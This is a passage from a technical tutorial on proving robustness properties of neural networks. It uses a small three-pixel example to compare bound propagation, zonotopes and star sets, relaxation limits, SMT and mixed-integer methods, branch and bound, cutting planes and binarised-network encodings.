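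In the three-pixel network, h1 and h2 each have a coefficient of 0.5. Writing the h1 term in terms of the pixels gives the coefficients (0.5, −0.5, 0), and doing the same for h2 gives (0, 0.5, −0.5). Their sum is (0.5, 0, −0.5), where the middle coefficient is zero because the x2 terms cancel.

The same step can be written as multiplication by the sparse matrix that represents the convolution. Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) used this matrix form in *AI2* to treat convolutional and fully connected layers alike. At the time, they knew of no sound analyser that could handle CNNs. An efficient program avoids building the matrix by spreading the coefficients with a transposed convolution, an operation that deep-learning software already provides for training.

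#### Summing where residual branches meet

Consider a small residual block with one input x between −1 and 1:

y = x − ReLU(x).

Here F applies a ReLU and then a weight of −1, and the shortcut adds x. The output is x when x is negative and 0 otherwise, so its true range is −1 to 0. Interval arithmetic gives a wider range of −2 to 1.

For an upper bound, the backward pass starts with a coefficient of 1 at the addition node and sends it along both branches. The shortcut delivers 1 to x. On the other branch, the weight turns the coefficient into −1 before it reaches the ReLU, so the verifier must use the lower line αx, and this branch delivers −α. The node x adds the two contributions:

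y ≤ (1 − α)x ≤ 1 − α.

With α = 1, the upper bound is 0, which is exact. With α = 0, it is 1, no better than the interval bound. For the lower bound, the upper line gives y ≥ x − (x + 1)/2 = (x − 1)/2 ≥ −1, which is also exact. A verifier that reduced each branch to numeric bounds before adding them would lose both exact bounds.

LeCates and Wu explain that Luna passes the accumulated constant along only one of an addition's inputs. If both branches carried a copy, the verifier would count the constant twice when the branches met again.

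### What auto_LiRPA and α-CROWN added

The verifier needs the range [l, u] of a ReLU's input before it can draw the two lines around that ReLU. Li and colleagues' tutorial recommends running the same backward pass from that input, as though it were the network's output. That pass requires the input ranges of the earlier ReLUs, and so on back to the first layer, where intervals are already exact if the inputs form a box. A single backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, but a convolutional layer may contain many thousands of neurons that each need a range. Luna saves time by doing an interval pass first and running backward passes only for the neurons that might be unstable. Memory is also an obstacle in large CNNs.

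Shi and colleagues credit Xu and colleagues with extending linear bound propagation from chains of layers to general computational graphs. The resulting tool, auto_LiRPA, can handle operations other than ReLU. The α,β-CROWN verifier uses auto_LiRPA and supports operations such as sigmoid, sine, division and softmax. A programmer can add any operation that has computable linear lower and upper bounds.

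A verifier can also include the property in the graph. To show that class t scores higher than class i, it can append a node that subtracts one score from the other, then bound the difference. This usually gives a tighter result than bounding each score separately and comparing the ranges, because both scores depend on the same pixels and much of that dependence may cancel.

α-CROWN addresses the free choice of the lower slopes. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a correct bound, so a program can search for the values that give the best one. It computes the output bound, takes its gradient with respect to all the slopes, changes them a little, and moves any slope that has left the interval from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end. In the residual block above, the upper bound is 1 − α, so the search pushes α up to 1 and finds the exact answer. The search can stop at any time, since the bound is valid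 at every step.

The best slopes for a lower bound on the output usually differ from the best ones for an upper bound, so LeCates and Wu optimise a separate set of slopes for each. They also note that, because the search optimises only the output bound, it may loosen the range of a ReLU in the middle of the network when that helps temporarily, and the looser range can make more ReLUs unstable in later layers. Luna guards against this by always using the tightest range found so far.

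In their tests on a graphics processor, with 20 optimisation steps, Luna took an average of 13 seconds per instance on a benchmark whose convolutional networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. auto_LiRPA took 25 seconds and produced bounds of the same average width. A tool can finish within seconds and still produce bounds too wide to decide the property.

Optimising the slopes α does not change the three-pixel network's upper bound of 1.5. Both ReLU outputs have positive coefficients, so the bound uses only the upper lines, which don't depend on α.

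### Zonotopes and star sets

A different family of methods carries a geometric shape forward through the network. One such shape, the zonotope, consists of a centre and a list of arrays called generators. Every point in it is the centre plus a sum of the generators, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. Values that depend on the same factor change together, and the zonotope preserves this relationship.

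Gehr and colleagues illustrate the choice of shape with four points, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and the linear expression 2x₁ − x₂. Its minimum over the points is −1, and the property to prove is that it is at least −2. The smallest box around the points contains (0, 3), where the expression is −3, so a box can't prove the property. The zonotope with centre (1, 2) and generators (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) contains all four points and gives a minimum of −2, which is just enough to prove it. The smallest convex polygon around the points gives the exact minimum, −1, but in high dimensions general polyhedra can have an enormous number of faces and corners.

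Convolution is easy to apply to a zonotope because the verifier only has to apply the filter to the centre and every generator, then add the bias to the centre alone. In the three-pixel network, the filter turns the generator for x2, (0, 0.5, 0), into (−0.5, 0.5), so increasing x2 raises h2 and lowers h1 by the same amount.

At an unstable ReLU, the standard zonotope method bounds the output between two parallel lines, which are z/2 and z/2 + 0.5 for the input range [−1, 1], and adds a generator to represent the uncertainty between them. For the three-pixel network, this gives −0.5 ≤ y ≤ 1.5. The upper bound matches CROWN's, but the lower bound is looser than the 0 that intervals give. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) identifies the parallel lines as the main difference between the zonotope method and methods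 like CROWN and DeepPoly, and reports that CROWN and DeepPoly achieve better results because they don't require the lines to be parallel.

A star set allows more general restrictions on the factors. Tumlin and colleagues define it by an anchor c, generators v₁, …, vₘ and a system of linear constraints Pα ≤ q. It contains the points

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, for all α with Pα ≤ q.

The α's here are the factors that multiply the generators and are unrelated to the slopes in α-CROWN. A zonotope is the special case in which the only constraints keep each factor between −1 and 1. In an ImageStar, the version for images, the anchor and generators are arrays with height, width and channel dimensions, so convolution applies to them directly.

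Such sets are efficient when few parameters control many pixels. For example, the earlier brightness change adds the same b, between −0.1 and 0.1, to every pixel of the strip (0.8, 0.3, 0.5). The strip is the anchor, the only generator is (1, 1, 1), and the constraints are −0.1 ≤ α₁ ≤ 0.1. The filter maps the anchor to (0.5, −0.2) and the generator to (0, 0), so the output set is a single point and the edge score is exactly 0.5.

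The NNV tool has two main modes for handling an unstable ReLU. The exact mode splits the star in two where z changes sign, so the number of stars can double at each unstable ReLU. The approximate mode keeps one star and adds a factor for the ReLU's output r, with three constraints, r ≥ 0, r ≥ z and r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), which together form a triangle around the graph of the ReLU.

The approximate star uses both 0 ≤ r and z ≤ r, which is more precise than CROWN's single lower line. With the same ranges [l, u], it can't give a wider bound than CROWN. But finding the range of a neuron then requires a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Solving one takes much longer than evaluating a formula, and there may be two for every neuron that could be unstable.

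Propagating sets also takes more computation as the number of generators grows. A box around a 32×32 colour image needs 3,072 generators, each as large as the image, and every convolution has to process them all. A backward pass avoids this because it carries coefficients only for the quantities it is bounding. Sets are therefore better suited to a brightness change, which needs far fewer generators, than to independent changes to every pixel.

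On the three-pixel network, with all pixels between 0 and 1, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Bounds on y | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 2 | about two runs of the network |
| Zonotope | −0.5 to 1.5 | one array per generator, and a new generator per unstable ReLU |
| CROWN or DeepPoly, lower slopes 0 | 0 to 1.5 | one backward pass per bounded value |
| Approximate star set | 0 to 1.5 | linear programs for the neurons' ranges |
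| True range | 0 to 1 | |

### The convex relaxation barrier

Three different methods all give a bound of 1.5. This is the tightest bound possible for any method that encloses each ReLU separately in a convex shape (one without dents or gaps), using only the range of that ReLU's input.

Over the range [−1, 1], the graph of the ReLU contains the points (−1, 0) and (1, 1). Any convex shape that contains both points also contains the line segment between them, including (0.5, 0.75). For the strip (1, 0.5, 0), h1 and h2 are both 0.5. Such a shape therefore allows each ReLU to output 0.75, so any method that uses these shapes must allow y = 1.5, although the network outputs 1.

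The triangle is the smallest convex shape around an unstable ReLU, and linear programming over the triangles of a whole network gives the best bound of this kind. Salman and colleagues proved that this limit, which they call the convex relaxation barrier, applies to a large class of earlier methods, including those that use the dual form of the optimisation problem. To measure how much the limit matters, they solved the linear programs exactly on a cluster of 1,000 machines, in experiments that took more than 22 years of processor time.

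They bounded the share of test digits that a network misclassifies for at least one allowed change. One of their small fully connected networks was trained on adversarial examples, which are images altered to cause mistakes. With changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, attacks and an exact solver showed that this network's share was between 16% and 34%. The optimal linear programs gave an upper bound of 62%, and a much faster approximate method gave 71%. Even the tightest version of the relaxation therefore left most of the gap between the approximate method's bound and the true share.

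For a network trained to have tight bounds, both methods came closer to the true share, which was 14.45%. The linear programs gave 17.24% and the fast method gave 18.32%. The barrier is therefore a serious problem for networks trained without verification in mind, but a much smaller one for networks trained to suit the verifier.

Salman and colleagues also looked for the largest ε at which each method could prove convolutional networks robust. For ordinarily and adversarially trained networks on the digit images, the provable ε was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest change with which an attack succeeded. Part of this gap may not be due to the relaxation, because an attack may miss smaller changes that would also work. The comparisons also used only ten images per dataset.

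### Ways past the barrier

The barrier depends on what the relaxation may use. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still treats one ReLU at a time, but encloses it together with the weighted sum before it and the bounds on that sum's inputs. For the three-pixel network, this permits

ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2 and ReLU(x2 − x3) ≤ x2.

Both inequalities hold whenever the pixels lie between 0 and 1. Adding them gives the exact bound y ≤ 1, which proves y ≤ 1.2. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* found such relaxations significantly stronger than the triangle relaxation. They are harder to use in a real CNN because the number of such inequalities grows exponentially with the number of inputs to a ReLU, so the verifier has to pick useful ones.

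In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss to the box of ReLU inputs rather than to the lines. They show that, for a given layer and objective, the best slopes in α-CROWN give the exact minimum over that box. In the three-pixel network, the box for (h1, h2) includes (1, 1), where y would be 2, although no strip produces that pair. The pairs that do occur form a hexagon, over which r1 + r2 never exceeds 1.

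Their method keeps more of the true shape by describing each layer's inputs as the image of the previous layer's set under the weights. They developed and tested it mainly for perturbations with a limited Euclidean length. A box fits these poorly because, in n dimensions, the corners of a box around a ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. On five image classifiers trained without special regularisation to make them easy to verify, the share of test images that were correctly classified and proved robust was 17 to 57.5 percentage points higher than with the best earlier methods. The gain may be smaller for the per-pixel boxes that most benchmarks use.

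Other methods enclose several ReLUs at once. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) does this only for a small subset of neurons because enclosing all of them jointly takes too long. It chooses them with the rules that verifiers use to decide which ReLU to split into cases, since those rules already identify neurons with poor individual bounds.

### Which networks allow exact bounds

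Could a network be written so that a cheap relaxation gives exact bounds? Baader and colleagues asked which piecewise linear functions have at least one ReLU network that a given method bounds exactly on every input box. For functions of a single variable, the answer is fairly encouraging:

- Intervals can be exact for every function that only rises or only falls.
- DeepPoly and the triangle can also be exact for every convex function, such as |x|. Intervals can't be exact for |x|, whatever network computes it.
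- Enclosing several ReLUs together can be exact for every piecewise linear function.

With two or more variables, some very simple functions have no ReLU network for which the triangle gives exact bounds on every box. One example is max(x1, x2), which is usually computed as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the triangle gives an upper bound of (x1 + x2 + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5, while the true maximum is 1.

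The match with the three-pixel network arises because, when x3 is 0, that network computes ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2, which is max(x1, x2). Rewriting it with different ReLUs therefore can't make the triangle relaxation exact on every box.

This result matters for max pooling, but the problem is easy to avoid. A tool that expands max pooling into ReLUs gets the bound of 1.5. A tool that keeps max pooling as one node can take the largest of the inputs' upper bounds, which gives the exact maximum of 1 even with plain intervals.

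For some network structures, one side of the bound is exact. *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (2026) studies ReLU networks whose weights after the first layer are all non-negative, which makes the output a convex function of the input. The paper proves that, at any fixed input, the lowest output the linear relaxation allows is the network's exact output. The three-pixel network belongs to this class because it adds its ReLUs with weights of 1, and the triangle relaxation gives its true minimum of 0. The theorem does not cover the maximum, which the property y ≤ 1.2 depends on.

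*Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) studies networks with one ReLU layer, using a graph that connects two unstable ReLUs if they share an input. It proves that a relaxation based on sums of squared polynomials is exact if each unstable ReLU shares inputs with at most one other and the output expression meets a further condition. The two ReLUs of the three-pixel network meet the condition on shared inputs, but those of an ordinary convolutional layer don't, because each filter position shares inputs with several neighbouring positions and with the same position of every other filter.

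Enclosing more ReLUs together doesn't remove the barrier in general. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) considered an ideal method that computes the smallest convex shape around each whole layer, however long that takes. In their example, the first layer maps a square of inputs to a set of points (u₁, u₂) shaped like a triangle with two thin spikes. Any convex shape around this set also contains the point (1, 1), which the layer never produces. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which has a minimum of 1 over the points the layer can produce but is 0 at (1, 1). The method therefore can't prove any lower bound above 0.

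Scaling up the final weights can make the error arbitrarily large. Treating several layers together doesn't help in general, because adding layers that pass their input along unchanged can separate the two parts of the network again. Mao and colleagues show that the ideal method becomes exact if one rewrites the network with extra ReLUs that clip the output to its true range. But constructing those ReLUs requires the exact bounds that the verifier is supposed to compute.

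A verifier can also reach exact bounds by dividing the inputs into pieces small enough that the network maps each one to a convex set at every layer. Mao and colleagues prove that their ideal method never needs more pieces in the worst case than methods that treat ReLUs separately, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. Bounding each piece takes far more computation with the ideal method, so using fewer pieces doesn't necessarily reduce the total work.

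## Exact answers by splitting cases

The bound of 1.5 on the three-pixel network is loose because the input of each ReLU can be positive or negative. Once both signs are fixed, the network is linear and its maximum is easy to compute, so a verifier can find the exact answer by working through the possible combinations of signs. With n unstable ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ combinations, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for n = 300. Exact verifiers differ mainly in how they avoid checking most of these combinations.

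### A Boolean formula written as a network

No known method avoids the exponential growth for every network. There is good reason to doubt that one exists, because verification is at least as hard as deciding whether a Boolean formula has a solution, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

Such a formula is a list of clauses that must all be true. Each clause is an "or" of literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. To turn the formula into a network, give each variable an input x between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and add up two kinds of terms:

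- For each variable, x − ReLU(2x − 1). This equals x up to 0.5 and 1 − x after that, so it is zero only at 0 and 1.
- For each clause, ReLU(1 − the sum of its literals), where a negated variable counts as 1 − x. When all inputs are 0 or 1, this is zero if at least one literal is true and 1 if none is.

The total s is never negative, and it can be zero exactly when the formula has a solution. Take the formula (p or q) and (not p or q) and (p or not q). Its network computes

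s = p − ReLU(2p − 1) + q − ReLU(2q − 1) + ReLU(1 − p − q) + ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(q − p),

which is zero at p = q = 1. Adding the clause (not p or not q) contributes ReLU(p + q − 1) and leaves the formula with no solution. All four clause terms are still zero at p = q = 0.5, but each variable term is 0.5 there, so s is 1.

If the formula has no solution, s is at least 1 everywhere. Rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1 must then leave some clause false, so all of that clause's literals round down to 0. Before rounding, each of these literals had the same value as its variable's own term. The clause term is at least 1 minus the sum of these values, and the variable terms add that sum back, provided no variable appears twice in a clause. The minimum of s is therefore either 0 or at least 1, so even a method that found it only to within 0.4 would solve the Boolean problem.

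The network above needs only one layer of ReLUs, since an input between 0 and 1 passes through a ReLU unchanged. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that one layer and simple specifications are enough for NP-hardness, and its expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), shows that the result holds when ReLU is the only activation. The result also applies to CNNs, because a filter as large as the image fits in only one position, which makes a layer of such filters a fully connected layer.

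Deciding whether a counterexample exists is also in NP. Guessing the sign of every ReLU's input leaves a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time.

NP-hardness describes the worst case. Networks built from difficult formulas look nothing like trained image classifiers, and a CNN with few unstable ReLUs on a small region may be easy to verify.

### Satisfiability modulo theories

Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combine two programs. One handles the "or" choices in a formula, and the other checks whether a set of linear inequalities has a common solution, usually with the simplex algorithm. For a ReLU with input h and output r, the choice is

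(h ≥ 0 and r = h) or (h ≤ 0 and r = 0).

To check y ≤ 1.2, the solver looks for a strip with y > 1.2. It picks one side of each "or" and uses the simplex algorithm to test whether the resulting inequalities are compatible. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that this doesn't scale because the solver may try every combination, with a separate call to simplex each time.

*Reluplex* (2017) extends simplex to postpone these choices. It treats h and r as separate variables, lets r temporarily differ from ReLU(h), and repairs the mismatches as it goes. In the three-pixel network, it might start from the strip (1, 0.5, 0), where h1 and h2 are both 0.5, with r1 and r2 both set to 0.61. All linear constraints hold and y is 1.22, but neither r equals the ReLU of its h. Lowering r1 to 0.5 means raising r2 to keep y above 1.2, and repairing r2 then disturbs something else.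 No strip has y > 1.2, so the repairs can never succeed, and the solver eventually has to split a ReLU into its two cases. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a framework for CNNs, notes that many ReLUs never need splitting, which makes the method practical.

*Reluplex* tested the method on ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Its networks are fully connected, with a few inputs and 300 ReLUs each, about ten times larger than earlier methods could analyze. Image classifiers proved harder for this approach. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) lists no verified instances for Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, on two benchmarks of larger image classifiers. On the same two benchmarks, a branch-and-bound verifier running on a graphics processor proved 119 and 135 instances.

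NeuralSAT, a more recent tool, keeps the SMT structure but replaces the exact linear solver with coarser bounds. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it also uses conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from Boolean solvers. Suppose the solver has set each of 20 ReLUs to active or inactive and reaches a contradiction that involves only the 3rd and the 17th, both active. It then records the clause "the 3rd or the 17th is inactive" and never again tries making both active, regardless of the other 18.

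### Mixed-integer programming

A ReLU can also be written with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. For an unstable ReLU with input z in the range [l, u] and output r, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, give the constraints

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u·a and r ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force r = z. If a = 0, the first and third force r = 0. Stable ReLUs don't need the variable a. The verification question becomes a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Industrial solvers for such problems have been developed over decades.

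These solvers begin by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating a from the four constraints then gives exactly the triangle relaxation. For the three-pixel network, the relaxed maximum is again 1.5. It is reached at the strip (1, 0.5, 0) with a = 0.75 for both ReLUs. The solver removes such fractional solutions by branching, which sets a to 0 in one subproblem and to 1 in another.

Tighter ranges [l, u] help here too. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN still uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks, after α-CROWN has tightened the ranges.

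### Branch and bound

Most current verifiers branch in the same way but compute the bounds themselves, using fast linear bound propagation. The verifier first bounds the whole problem and stops if the bound proves the property. Otherwise, it picks an unstable ReLU, splits the problem into the case where the ReLU's input is at most 0 and the case where it is at least 0, and bounds each one. It sets aside the cases it has proved and keeps splitting the rest.

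This finally proves y ≤ 1.2 for the three-pixel network. The verifier splits on h1 first:

1. If h1 ≤ 0, then r1 is 0 and y = r2 ≤ 1, which proves this case.
2. If h1 ≥ 0, then r1 = h1 and only r2 needs the upper line. This gives y ≤ h1 + (h2 + 1)/2 = x1 − x2/2 − x3/2 + 1/2, which still reaches 1.5 at the strip (1, 0, 0).

The second case needs another split, this time on h2:

- If h2 ≤ 0, then y = h1 = x1 − x2 ≤ 1.
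- If h2 ≥ 0, then y = h1 + h2 = x1 − x3 ≤ 1.

The three proved cases cover every strip, so y never exceeds 1. The verifier checked three cases instead of four because the case h1 ≤ 0 didn't need a split on h2. In a larger network with 100 unstable ReLUs, proving a case after five splits avoids checking up to 2⁹⁵ combinations of ReLU states separately.

For the false property y ≤ 0.9, the same search finds the counterexample (1, 0, 0) by maximising y in the case h1 ≥ 0 and h2 ≤ 0.

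#### Making use of the split conditions

The three-pixel proof used only the simpler formula for the ReLU, not the fact that a split condition such as h1 ≥ 0 rules out some strips. In larger networks, ignoring these conditions makes the bounds much looser. A linear programming solver can include these conditions as extra constraints, but it is slow and hard to run in parallel on a graphics processor.

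Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, build the conditions into bound propagation. Take the case where h1 and h2 are both at least 0, and suppose the verifier wants a lower bound on y = x1 − x3. Over the whole box, the minimum is −1, at x1 = 0 and x3 = 1, but no such strip satisfies both conditions. For any multipliers β1 and β2 that are at least 0,

y ≥ x1 − x3 − β1·h1 − β2·h2,

because the subtracted terms can't be negative in this case. With β1 = β2 = 1, everything on the right cancels and the bound becomes 0, which is exact.

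Every choice of non-negative multipliers gives a correct bound, so the verifier can adjust the multipliers by gradient steps to tighten the bound, as α-CROWN does with the slopes. If the relaxed constraints of a case exclude every input, increasing the multipliers raises the lower bound without limit, and the verifier can drop the case. Wang and colleagues report verification up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programming. If time runs out, the worst bound among the remaining cases is still valid for the whole problem.

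#### Splitting the inputs

A verifier can also split the input region. Cutting the range of x2 into quarters gives four boxes, and the worst CROWN bound among them is exactly 1.2, just enough to prove the property. The bound gets closer to 1 with finer cuts of x2 but never reaches it, whereas the ReLU splits gave exactly 1.

Input splitting works well when there are few inputs, as in control systems. Li and colleagues write that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of the resulting boxes at once on a graphics processor. Input splitting is nearly useless when every pixel of an image can change independently, because halving the range of one pixel out of thousands barely changes the bound.

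Activations such as the sigmoid and the sine stay curved after a split, and zero may be a poor place to split them. Shi and colleagues compute good split points in advance and store them in a table. They choose the point that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower linear bounds on its two sides. On a network with sine activations, their full method, which also has a new rule for choosing which neurons to split, raised the share of verified instances from 4% to 60%.

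### Cutting planes

A cutting plane removes impossible solutions such as a = 0.75 without the extra subproblems that branching creates. It is an inequality that every feasible solution of the mixed-integer program satisfies but some relaxed solutions violate. For example, the inequalities r1 ≤ 1 − x2 and r2 ≤ x2, which gave the exact bound earlier, exclude the relaxed solution with r1 = r2 = 0.75 for the strip (1, 0.5, 0).

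Zhang and colleagues noticed that the best neural network verifiers sometimes timed out on instances that a general mixed-integer solver finished fairly quickly, occasionally without branching. The specialised verifiers mainly lacked cutting planes. Zhang and colleagues' method, GCP-CROWN, extends bound propagation to handle these cuts, which are inequalities that can combine values from any layers with the 0-or-1 variables. A mixed-integer solver with branching switched off generates the cuts on the CPU while branch and bound runs on the GPU.

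GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every instance of oval20, a benchmark of small CNNs, and took under five seconds per instance on average. On the harder oval21, it verified twice as many instances as the best tool in the 2021 competition.

Cuts can also come from the search itself. The clause from the SMT example, "the 3rd or the 17th is inactive", is the same as the inequality a₃ + a₁₇ ≤ 1. A later method, BICCOS, infers cuts in this way from subproblems the verifier has already proved.

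### Clipping

After a split, the ranges of the other hidden neurons could become tighter too. Verifiers usually keep the original ranges, because recomputing them for thousands of neurons in every subproblem takes too long. Clip-and-Verify updates them with little computation, using linear inequalities that bound propagation has already produced.

In the three-pixel network, the first CROWN pass gave y ≤ (x1 − x3 + 2)/2. This proves y ≤ 1.2 for every strip with x1 − x3 ≤ 0.4, so only strips with x1 − x3 > 0.4 remain. These all have x1 > 0.4 and x3 < 0.6, so the verifier can shrink the box to those ranges. In the smaller box, h1 and h2 lie between −0.6 and 1, the upper lines fit more closely, and the bound drops from 1.5 to 1.375. A second round lowers it to about 1.22 and a third to about 1.02, which proves the property without splitting.

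Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. Their other variant, complete clipping, keeps the inequality instead of replacing the remaining region with a box, and computes each neuron's range subject to it. With a single inequality, this means finding the best value of one multiplier, which takes little more computation than sorting a list. With several inequalities, the program adjusts one multiplier at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds, compared with 2.47 seconds for a commercial linear programming solver that they stopped after ten iterations.

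The number of subproblems fell by up to 96%, but that figure comes from a control benchmark with few inputs. On another benchmark, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems and still nearly doubled the total time. For image classifiers, the gains in verified instances are smaller but consistent:

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | β-CROWN with clipping | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Most that could hold |
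|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 22 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| cifar10-resnet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| cifar100-2024 | 119 | 126 | 121 | 131 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 135 | 140 | 138 | 144 | 157 |

Even the best combination left 37 of the 168 candidate instances in cifar100-2024 undecided. All of these methods are complete in theory, so they should be able to decide the rest given enough time.

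### Choosing the next ReLU

The order of splits can change the search time from seconds to days, though it doesn't affect whether the final answer is correct. In the three-pixel network, the two ReLUs are interchangeable, so either can be split first. In a large CNN, splitting one neuron may improve the bound a great deal, while splitting another may do nothing.

The most reliable rule, strong branching, tries every candidate and measures the improvement, which is too slow at every step. Wang and colleagues describe two faster rules. BaBSR estimates the improvement for each neuron with a quick formula and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered Smart Branching takes the few best candidates from BaBSR, runs bound propagation on each, and picks the one with the largest improvement. Shi and colleagues get better estimates by reusing the linear bounds they already have, and their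 method also works for activations other than ReLU.

Lu and Kumar (2020), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, trained a graph neural network to choose which ReLU to split. Its input is the graph of the CNN under verification, with a node for each neuron and features such as the neuron's current bounds. It passes information forward through the layers and back again, then scores every unstable ReLU. It learned from examples produced by strong branching, a slow rule that it imitates in a fraction of the time. On several CNNs, it cut both the number of branches and the running time by roughly half compared with the best hand-written rule. A version trained on a small CNN also worked well on larger ones.

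*Towards Robust Machine Learning with Graph Neural Networks* (Jaeckle, 2022) uses a graph neural network to compute bounds instead of choosing splits. The network predicts a solution to the dual of the relaxed problem, a companion problem in which every allowed solution gives a valid lower bound. A poor solution loosens the bound but does not invalidate it. Learned branching is similarly safe, because a bad choice only wastes time.

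Leading verifiers don't seem to have adopted learned branching. Kaulen and colleagues reproduce the teams' own descriptions of α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV and nnenum for the 2025 competition, and none of the descriptions mentions it. One plausible explanation is that graphics processors now bound each subproblem so quickly that running a second neural network to choose the split no longer saves time. The hand-written rules have also improved since 2020.

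### Model checking on a graph of states

Model checking comes from hardware and software verification. It describes a system as a graph whose nodes are states and whose arrows are possible steps, then searches for a path to a forbidden state. This graph is different from the network's computational graph.

*FANNet* (Naseer, Minhas and colleagues, 2019) gave such a description of a neural network to an existing model checker, nuXmv. The network is fully connected, with 6 input nodes, 20 hidden neurons and 2 outputs, and distinguishes two types of leukemia from the activity of five genes. A step in the graph adds noise to the inputs and leads to the resulting diagnosis. The checker starts with a wide range of noise and narrows it until no misclassification remains. Noise of up to 11% in either direction did not change the diagnosis for any correctly classified test sample.

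That result covers only whole-number percentages of noise, so it is weaker than a proof over a continuous region. Five genes with 23 noise levels each have about 6.4 million combinations, which an ordinary program could try one by one.

FANNet's main weakness was the size of its state graph, which listed every noise combination separately. *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation* (Naseer, Hasan and Shafique, 2023) represents the noise symbolically and merges states with the same diagnosis, so a network with C output classes needs only C + 1 states. The new version, FANNet+, was up to 8,000 times faster. FANNet had found no misclassification in which one particular gene had positive noise, but the larger set of counterexamples from FANNet+ indicated that this can happen occasionally.

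FANNet+ handled networks with 141, 622 and 13,305 parameters, the largest being the ACAS Xu networks. But it checked the ACAS Xu safety properties with some or all of the inputs fixed at sampled values, so finding no violation doesn't prove that the properties hold.

All of these networks are fully connected and very small compared with those used for image classification. Model checking also helps little with feed-forward networks, because it is most useful for systems that run through many steps, such as communication protocols. A classifier takes one step from input to output, and all the difficulty is in the arithmetic of that step.

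### Binarised networks

In a binarised network, nearly all weights and all values passed between blocks of layers are either −1 or +1. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues showed in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* how to translate such a network exactly into a Boolean formula, so that a standard Boolean solver can verify the network.

Each neuron computes a weighted sum, applies batch normalisation and outputs the sign. Since batch normalisation only rescales and shifts the sum, the neuron compares a sum of +1s and −1s with a threshold. The sum is a whole number, so rounding the threshold up to the next whole number does not change the output. The comparison then becomes a condition of the form "at least D of these literals are true", which a chain of simple clauses can encode as a running count.

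One of their examples uses the same weights as the filter of the three-pixel network, (1, −1). With their values for the bias and batch normalisation, the neuron outputs +1 exactly when x1 − x2 ≥ −1. When each input is either −1 or +1, this fails only if x1 is −1 and x2 is +1, so the neuron reduces to "x1 or not x2".

The tested network reads handwritten digits and has four hidden layers with 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons. Its formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses, and the largest had 3 million variables and 12 million clauses. With changes of one brightness level per pixel and a limit of five minutes, the solver decided 180 of 200 images. Integer programming decided 130 on the same problem.

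Larger changes were harder to verify on a version of the dataset with photographic backgrounds. With an allowed change of one brightness level, the solver decided 191 of 200 images and proved 138 of them robust. With five levels, it decided 104 and proved 3 robust. Some of the drop in robustness proofs reflects the network itself, because more images have a counterexample when the allowed change is larger.

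Narodytska and colleagues note that convolutional layers allow a similar encoding because they are also linear, but their test network had none. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, later verified binarised convolutional networks on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They used a Boolean solver that handles the "at least D" conditions directly, and trained the networks to keep those conditions small. These encodings can't verify an ordinary CNN that is already in use, because an engineer has to choose binarisation before training.

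## Verifying a smaller network in place of the full one

Removing some of a network's unstable ReLUs can save an exact verifier a lot of time. For a proof about the smaller network to count, that network must over-approximate the original. For the allowed inputs, it has to be able to produce every output that the original produces, though it may also produce others. If none of its outputs breaks the property, none of the original's does either. (A circuit is also a smaller network taken from a larger one, but researchers choose circuits to explain a behaviour, and a circuit usually comes with no such guarantee.)

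If the smaller network breaks the property, the original may still satisfy it. The verifier then restores some of what it removed and repeats the check. This loop, called abstraction and refinement, comes from hardware and software verification.

### A free value in place of a neuron

In the three-pixel network, ReLU(h2) always lies between 0 and 1. Replacing it with a free value t in that range gives a smaller network with one ReLU:

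y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + t.

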